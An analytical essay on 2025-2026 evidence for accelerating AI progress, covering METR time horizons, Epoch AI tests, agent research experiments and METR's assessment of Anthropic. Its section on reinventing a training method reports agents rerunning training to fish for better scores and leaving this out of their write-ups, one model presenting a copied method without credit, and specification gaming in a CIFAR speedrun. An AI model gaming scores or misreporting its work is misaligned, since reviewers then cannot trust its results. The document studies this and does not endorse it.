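
In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, though this was based on few models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days before that.

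METR has since changed its tasks twice:

| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | New, harder set | Up to late 2026 | About 3.6 months |

Some of the change between the first two rows comes from the change in tasks. For models released since 2023, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161) on the new ones. On the new tasks, the time horizon of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. These shifts made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

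The January task set soon became too easy. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then built a set with much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that on the tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

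A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost twice as fast as the original trend, but it isn't faster than the January estimate of 2.9 months for models since 2024. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that progress sped up around 2024 and has been fast but fairly steady since. The difference between 2.9 and 3.6 months doesn't show a slowdown, because the two estimates use different tasks. Points from the two sets can't be joined into one trend for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the January tasks at the end of 2025. An increase from that to 27 hours in about a year would imply a doubling every five months, which METR didn't find on either set.

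### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The choice of tasks can change the trend, so it helps to look for acceleration in several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four: Epoch's own capability index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Steady progress makes a straight line on each.

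Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and judged them by how well they predicted later models' results. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, compared the curve's predictions with results from the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This is a much better test than measuring how closely each curve fits the known points, because a flexible curve can fit those points closely and still predict badly.

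Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines predicted scores on these measures best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Epoch couldn't determine the exact shape of the trend, because several other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well.

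Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools, a setup that companies have not focused on in training. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so there must be a quick and reliable way to check the results. A computer can run a program's tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known one, but it can't easily check whether a research question is good. Epoch therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to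 check.

An advocate of ordinary progress can easily explain this result: people invented a new training method that worked well where computers can check the answers, and progress moved to a steeper line. METR found a later rise in the index scores of Anthropic's internal models, after October 2025, but Epoch ran its test too early to provide much evidence about that rise.

Written reasoning doesn't explain all the recent progress, though. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers tested OpenAI's model on problems it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and estimated a 50 per cent horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because the problems are now almost too easy to measure the model, but even its lower end is ahead of that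 forecast.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the proofs of 2026

Some of the most striking results of 2026 come from areas where a computer can check success. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test with interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November, Mowshowitz quoted results verified by ARC Prize in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

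Steady progress can produce score gains that look like acceleration, such as a rise from under 1 per cent to 70 per cent in eight months. If a test's problems are all about equally hard, models fail nearly all of them until they can handle that difficulty, and then they soon solve most of them. The score stays low for a long time, rises sharply and levels off near 100 per cent, even if ability grows at a constant rate.

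Mathematics has no such maximum score. On 26 October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve a certain kind of logic problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, had verified the result. A month later OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts had considered one of the two big open problems in the field. In November people also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

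These proofs are strong evidence that AI can do more than recombine what people already know how to do. They are weaker evidence about how fast AI can improve itself, because a new training method has to work in experiments that use scarce chips, while a mathematician can check a proof without building anything. No one can say how much harder one open problem is than another, so we can't tell from a list of solved problems whether progress is accelerating.

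### A year of progress from 27 hours

Suppose the best public model now has a time horizon of 27 hours. The table shows what would happen if horizons went back to doubling every seven months, kept doubling every 3.6 months, or accelerated so that each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last (3.6 months, then 3.2, then 2.9).

| Time from now | Every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter |
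|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 hours | 85 hours | 90 hours |
| 1 year | 90 hours | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| 2 years | 290 hours | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |

Measurement error could make these cases hard to tell apart. METR (2026) reviewed its own methods in March and found that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions. An estimate of 270 hours would then have a range of 135 to 540, and the accelerating case, at 390, is well inside it. The slow case, at 90 hours, is outside that range, but its own range of 45 to 180 would overlap it slightly.

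A trend over many models is more reliable than a single model's time horizon, because a mistake in the tasks tends to move all the models' horizons in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR should therefore be able to tell a seven-month doubling time from a 3.6-month one after a year.

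The accelerating case is much harder to detect. Its doublings take 3.1 months on average over the first year, only 13 per cent less than the 3.6 months under steady growth. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's January estimate, whose interval ran from 18 per cent below the central value to 23 per cent above it. Unless the new tasks give a far more precise trend, a year of results would be consistent with both steady growth and an acceleration that would reach infinity in three years if it could continue.

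A stronger acceleration would show up sooner. If each doubling took 20 per cent less time than the last, the horizon would reach about 820 hours after a year, three times the steady figure. That gap is as large as the one between the steady and slow cases. A year of data can therefore rule out a strong acceleration or a return to the old trend, but not a mild acceleration.

Waiting longer would help only if METR could still measure the models. After two years, the mild acceleration and the steady trend would differ by a factor of almost 14, which would be easy to see in principle. But by then even the steady trend would have reached tasks that take a person 16 months, at METR's 167 working hours per month. Timing several people on many tasks of that length would be impractical, so METR could no longer use its present method.

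### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Critics often say the tasks behind the METR chart are too tidy. The tasks come with clear instructions and need little background, and a program decides whether the agent has succeeded. Real work often depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. METR accepts this, and says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's full day of work. It found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

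For a takeoff, it matters more whether ability grows more slowly on messy tasks than on tidy ones. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas such as self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends across areas, although the length of tasks that models could complete varied widely and the data for many of these areas were less reliable.

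These checks make it less likely that the trend exists only on tidy software tasks, but they can't rule it out, because a program could score even METR's messier tasks. The November tests also included work that needs judgement, where models remain weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, of "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the change and was not surprised by the result.

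Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the chart badly misleads people about both the level and the growth of real ability. He compares it with figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on agents working inside those companies. Using scores on Epoch's index, he estimates that the best models had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

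Part of this gap comes from Naam's conversion. METR's own figure of up to 27 hours is for 50 per cent success. If the 80 per cent horizon is still about a fifth of that, it is 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Tasks that no agent could complete may explain more of the gap, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks.

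Even so, a 27-fold gap is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of a researcher's work. Naam's finding about growth matters more for the dispute over takeoff. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's extrapolated trend would predict. Four months is short, but if the difference lasts for another year, it will be strong evidence that progress on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to research.

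### Few long tasks and noisy times

METR knows least about the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. In a March review, METR found that about 80 per cent of estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length. Single human attempts were not much better, with 80 per cent within a factor of about 3.

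Errors of this size don't simply cancel out. Tasks with the longest estimated times are more likely to have been overestimated, so a model that completes them gets too much credit. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction, which is that METR ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

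A handful of tasks can also change the result for a single model. When METR excluded the roughly 15 per cent of its tasks that are public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems that involve making something run faster or score higher, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

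These problems make individual horizons unreliable but affect the trend less, unless the error grows with the length of the task. For example, if METR happened to find better people for its harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time would also be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

### Saturation

Once a model succeeds on nearly every task, the fitted curve depends heavily on details that should hardly matter. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This change improved the model's results but lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve could fall more steeply, so it reached 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

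Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which reduced these horizons by up to 20 per cent. As METR argues, such changes mostly stay within the published intervals, but the intervals had become so wide that this is only weak evidence that the estimates are reliable.

METR responded to saturation mainly by building harder tasks, so the November figure deserves more weight than the last figures from the January set. The new tasks will saturate too. At the November pace, models' time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a full working month in nine and a half months. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

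### Scales on which equal steps mean equal gains

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale with equal steps like a thermometer's, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't measure how much better. Without equal steps, Lewis argues, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling.

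Suppose four models released a year apart have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but it is steady if measured in doublings. But if the fourth model could do hardly any research that the third couldn't, progress in the ability that matters for a takeoff would have almost stopped.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

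GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors passed through this easy range on their way to the one-hour horizons of early 2025. The chart probably somewhat overstates how much the models improved in those years. Growth since then has come in a harder range, which if anything makes the recent pace more impressive. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they want them shown next to a plot of how human time relates to difficulty, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

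Human time is a unit people understand. METR can describe what an eight-hour task involves, while a point on a capability index means nothing outside the index. Time horizons are therefore useful for deciding what to trust an agent with, but Lewis's objection still applies, because eight-hour tasks may not be exactly one step harder than four-hour tasks.

Lewis's objection also applies to capability indexes, including the one behind METR's acceleration factor for Anthropic. A rise from 15 points a year to 29 is a doubling of progress only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as one lower down. This problem affects the loop-strength calculation by Cunningham and colleagues less, because it multiplies the extra research effort from each index point by the number of points gained from better software. Rescaling the index so that each point represented half as much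 improvement would halve the first number and double the second, leaving the result unchanged.

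## Experiments that give agents real research work

A quick test can't measure how well an agent judges whether to give up on an idea after a bad week. So in 2026 several groups gave agents problems from real research and compared the results with what people had achieved.

### Reinventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Neither model had seen the human paper or could use the internet. Each had to improve on a strong existing method for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. This meant finding an idea, writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results.

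In reinforcement learning, a model may write a long program and get only a pass or fail mark, which gives little information about where the mistake was. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), addresses this weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model also gets detailed feedback, such as an error message, and reassesses its attempt. For each token (a word or piece of a word), SDPO compares how likely the model was to choose it before and after seeing the feedback. Training then discourages the choices that the feedback made less likely, so one failed attempt can yield thousands of small corrections.

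Neither agent's method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and counted only improvements within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15 per cent. For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would have scored 51.5. This small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline.

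Epoch had to correct the scores because both models repeated nearly identical training runs when they were struggling. Training involves chance, so picking the best of many runs can make a useless method look good. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 noted that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up said nothing about the repeated runs, and Fable 5's gave them only a brief mention. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

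Epoch used only one method, which is a small sample, and set a hard target by choosing one that had already worked. Researchers try many ideas that never become papers, and a typical human team with the same budget might not have found anything as good as SDPO either. The experiment shows that two models fell far short of a successful human project. To compare them with an average researcher, Epoch would have to give the same problem and the same chips to people who hadn't read the paper.

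### Models that already knew the method

Before Epoch finished its write-up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data were more recent and probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score of any model, but it based its method on a partial copy of SDPO without saying so. It had also searched the starting code for the name SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, abandoned it after several bad experiments, and then presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score.

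Astra may have done better than Sol because it is a better researcher, because it remembered the answer, or both. Their scores therefore can't go on the same trend line, and the improvement is poor evidence of growing originality.

The newer models' failures are easier to interpret than their gains. They had a head start and still didn't match the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Evidently an agent needs more than the idea. It also has to carry the idea out, notice why an experiment has failed, and fix it. It is odd that this is so hard for models that write most of the code at the companies that made them.

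### Questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the research questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. Each paper's authors wrote out their main question for an agent without hinting at promising approaches, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from its training data.

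Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days. It had $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for chips, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken chip servers, and people had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. The authors still gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other paper 1, a strong reject. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

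Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to see what went wrong. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own first ideas, but dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents stop exploring early in trial runs and had told these two to explore for longer, but the instruction didn't help. Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

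The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers for criticism. In fifteen rounds of revision, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but addressing the criticisms required different experiments.

The AI reviews found many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed the serious ones among many minor complaints. If an AI reviewer can reliably recognise good research, companies could use it to train models to do better research by reinforcement learning, much as they now use program tests to train models to write better code. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. Running the same reviewers on a mixture of good and bad papers would show whether they can tell them apart.

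Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions before seeing any results. Their median probability that a paper would get at least a weak accept was 30 per cent. They were roughly right about the agents' judgement, with ten of the twelve expecting shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take. But they were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

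### How far the two rejections can be trusted

The reviewers may have been harsh because they knew that an AI had written the papers, and because they had spent months answering the same questions themselves. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are also the best-known advocates of the view that AI progress is ordinary. They published the expert reviews, along with the full logs for one of the two papers, so others can check their interpretation. The agents' own AI reviewers had also rejected the work, so bias probably doesn't explain the scores of 1 and 2.

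A more serious objection is that the fault may lie in the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an ARC reasoning test rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of discarding it. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of their experiments with Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software for its own models, and saw nearly all the same failures. A bad scaffold is therefore less likely to be the main cause, though one designed for long research projects might still do better than either of the two they used.

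Two papers are also a small sample. An agent good enough to get 30 per cent of its papers accepted would still have two out of two rejected about half the time. With ten papers, it would have all of them rejected less than 3 per cent of the time. The scores were not close to acceptance, so they are stronger evidence than the count alone, but they can't show how often agents would succeed on other questions. MINT Research notes that CRUX, the Princeton project behind the study, had already used an agent to build an app and publish it on the App Store, so the same kind of system can evidently finish a long project when the goal is clear.

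Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of the kind that Epoch saw. Their agents started with bold claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Epoch's agents had a single score to raise, which may explain the difference. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents had to train a small image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Fable 5 was the best both at the task and at gaming its rules. Agents have beaten human experts on several such problems, where they can try a change, check the score and try again.

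### METR's judgement tasks

In one of METR's November tests of judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts of the AI-designed evaluations are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also quoted METR's grading of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR's wording is the better guide, and by that wording the designs have only just reached an acceptable standard. Both statements could be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth a researcher's time to build.

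Going from clearly below to borderline in a year is progress, but it is hard to say how much. The grades are a few researchers' opinions on a coarse scale, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time like the one METR reports for time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor said that a fuller understanding would take much more research.

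Two other tests from the autumn go a little further in separating judgement from execution. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered 11 tasks and six models, and that the verdict was "not yet". The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his own work, and AI had failed every task. Some of the improvement may come from different tasks and from grading that gives credit for partly finished work. With such grading, an article could score 65 per cent and still need rewriting.

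*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Political economy is very different from AI research, but choosing questions is the part of research taste that *AI 2027* predicts will be automated last. Hall and Myers also cite a much more optimistic analysis, which found that AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Both results could be true if models have become good at choosing the next experiment in a project but not at choosing the project.

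### Trials with human developers

Researchers can also measure how much AI helps people who stay in charge of the work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Without random assignment, developers might have saved AI for the easy tasks. Using data from February to June 2025, METR (2026) reports that AI slowed the developers down by 20 per cent, although they thought it had sped them up.

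The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much, but the developers' mistake about their own speed still matters. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people put the value of their work with AI at a median of 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, depending on the question, and their speed at 3 times. Looking back, they put the value at 1.3 times for March 2025, during the period when METR had measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value as well as speed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give a reason to discount self-reports, including those of AI companies' staff. METR's own employees, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

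METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but in February 2026 it announced that the data were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do some of their work without AI. Others held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, but METR would find no effect if the developer kept those five tasks out of the trial.

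Timing single tasks has also become misleading, because many developers run several agents at once. A developer might work on three tasks together and finish them all in two hours, when each would have taken an hour and a half if done one at a time. Each task would appear to take a third longer, even though the developer did four and a half hours' work in two.

Some posts announced that METR's second trial had found an 18 per cent productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR never claimed this. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If AI helped more with the tasks that developers expected it to help with, and they held those tasks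 back from the trial, the true effect was probably larger than 6 per cent. METR itself concluded, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

In November, METR tried a design that lets every participant use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

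Repeating this design with each new model would show whether the gain from one model to the next is growing. Measuring how much faster people work with AI than without it would require people who still agree to work without it. This pilot used only one task, which had an obvious score, so a gain of 1.8 times on making a script faster probably overstates the gain on research as a whole.

### Lasting bottleneck or temporary lag

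The experiments gave fairly consistent results on what agents could do in 2026. Agents could do the engineering in a research project but could not be relied on to choose an approach, judge their own results or change course. Supporters of the two views disagree about what this implies for later models.

On one reading, judgement and originality are a lasting bottleneck. Nobody has an easy, reliable way to check whether research is good, so reinforcement learning could keep improving coding quickly while judgement improves slowly. The uneven acceleration Epoch AI found in April fits this reading. The bottleneck would still allow a large speed-up. If judgement takes a fifth of researchers' time and AI never helps with it, researchers could become up to five times as fast once everything else is nearly instant.

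On the other reading, judgement lags behind coding by a few generations of models. METR's graders rated designs clearly below the bar at first and borderline a year later, and results on Epoch's tests of its own staff's work improved in eight months. The coauthors' wrong prediction about engineering is also a warning, since it concerned a weakness that many people had recently thought serious. Supporters of this reading can also argue that AI already has part of the judgement it needs, the ability to recognise a bad experiment, because the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations noticed faults that the agents then failed to fix.

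The second reading has slightly more support, because judgement improved in both cases that researchers have examined twice. But both comparisons are rough, and neither involved finding an original idea. There is much better evidence that judgement improves than that it will catch up.

Epoch plans to repeat its test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models. If models that haven't seen the answer rise from 15 per cent of the human gain to 30 and then 60 over the next few generations, across several methods, judgement is probably just lagging. If they stay near 15 per cent while their coding scores keep rising, judgement looks like a lasting bottleneck. In the shadow evaluations, a few acceptances out of ten papers would also suggest a lag. Ten more rejections would suggest a lasting bottleneck, especially if the agents still settled on an approach within hours and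 left most of their budget unspent.

An acceptance would be weak evidence of research ability if people had chosen the agent's direction halfway through, and so would a high score on Epoch's test if the model had read the paper. Both tests would be much more informative if human teams worked on the same questions with the same budgets, because nobody knows how often good researchers would succeed under those conditions.

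Even a lasting bottleneck in judgement might not prevent a takeoff. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is raising a well-defined score. If most of it is raising scores, a small number of people could choose the directions while agents did nearly everything else. Agents might then keep failing shadow evaluations while progress at the companies kept speeding up.

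## Measurements inside AI companies

The most direct evidence about a takeoff comes from inside AI companies, but outsiders rarely see much of it. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its internal data, and METR published its assessment on 5 November.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw forecasts for a future model and measurements from different stages of training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Its scores for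 those models therefore came from Anthropic.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The limit is important because the agents in this year's research experiments did worst at the parts of the work that nobody could specify well.

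### From test scores to 1.9

The 1.9-fold acceleration is a ratio of two slopes on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Epoch's index gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of scores. Some models have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one. Their scores tie the two together, so researchers can compare an early model with a recent one even if the two never took the same test.

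METR dates each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. Measured this way, scores rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast. Mixing internal and public release dates would distort the slope, because at 29 points a year a two-month gap between them amounts to almost five points.

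Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7, in the technical report for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9. From the released models alone, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the underlying pace never changed. A jump of 14 points on top of the old 15 a year would also add up to 29 in the first year, but the next year's gain would fall back to 15. Mowshowitz thinks the newer unreleased models rule out that explanation. METR says only that they make a lasting change look more plausible.

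The 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. It also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

The assumed distribution of task difficulty can determine whether progress appears to be slowing down or speeding up. Suppose that a model solves every task below its ability and fails the rest, and that three successive models score 50, 90 and 99 per cent on a benchmark. If task difficulty follows a normal distribution, the models' abilities are 0, 1.28 and 2.33, so the second gain is smaller than the first and progress is slowing down. The formula above corresponds to a distribution with more tasks at the extremes. It puts the same three models at 0, 2.20 and 4.60, so the second gain is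 slightly larger and progress is speeding up. METR found that most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't establish which assumption is right.

This problem is worse when benchmarks are saturated, because under the formula a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent. A few faulty questions can therefore change a strong model's score a lot. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

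When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the measured acceleration is probably an artefact of the index. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would cast less doubt on the higher figure. METR has not published evidence that shows which explanation is right.

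The factor also depends on the reference period. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison. If its normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the factor would be 1.6.

Every estimate in METR's published range is above 1, which is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has sped up. The evidence for a twofold speedup is much weaker, at least in what METR was allowed to publish.

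### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This is the weakest step in the assessment because, although METR could measure how fast Anthropic's models improved, nobody can observe how fast they would have improved if the same people had worked that year without AI.

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation for the speed-up, faster growth in training compute, but had to use judgement to weigh the others. One researcher said that trying an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so the team skipped some experiments, and that with AI it tests far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Compute for experiments is another possible factor, and Tadepalli's estimate, which counts it separately, puts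 AI's share below half.

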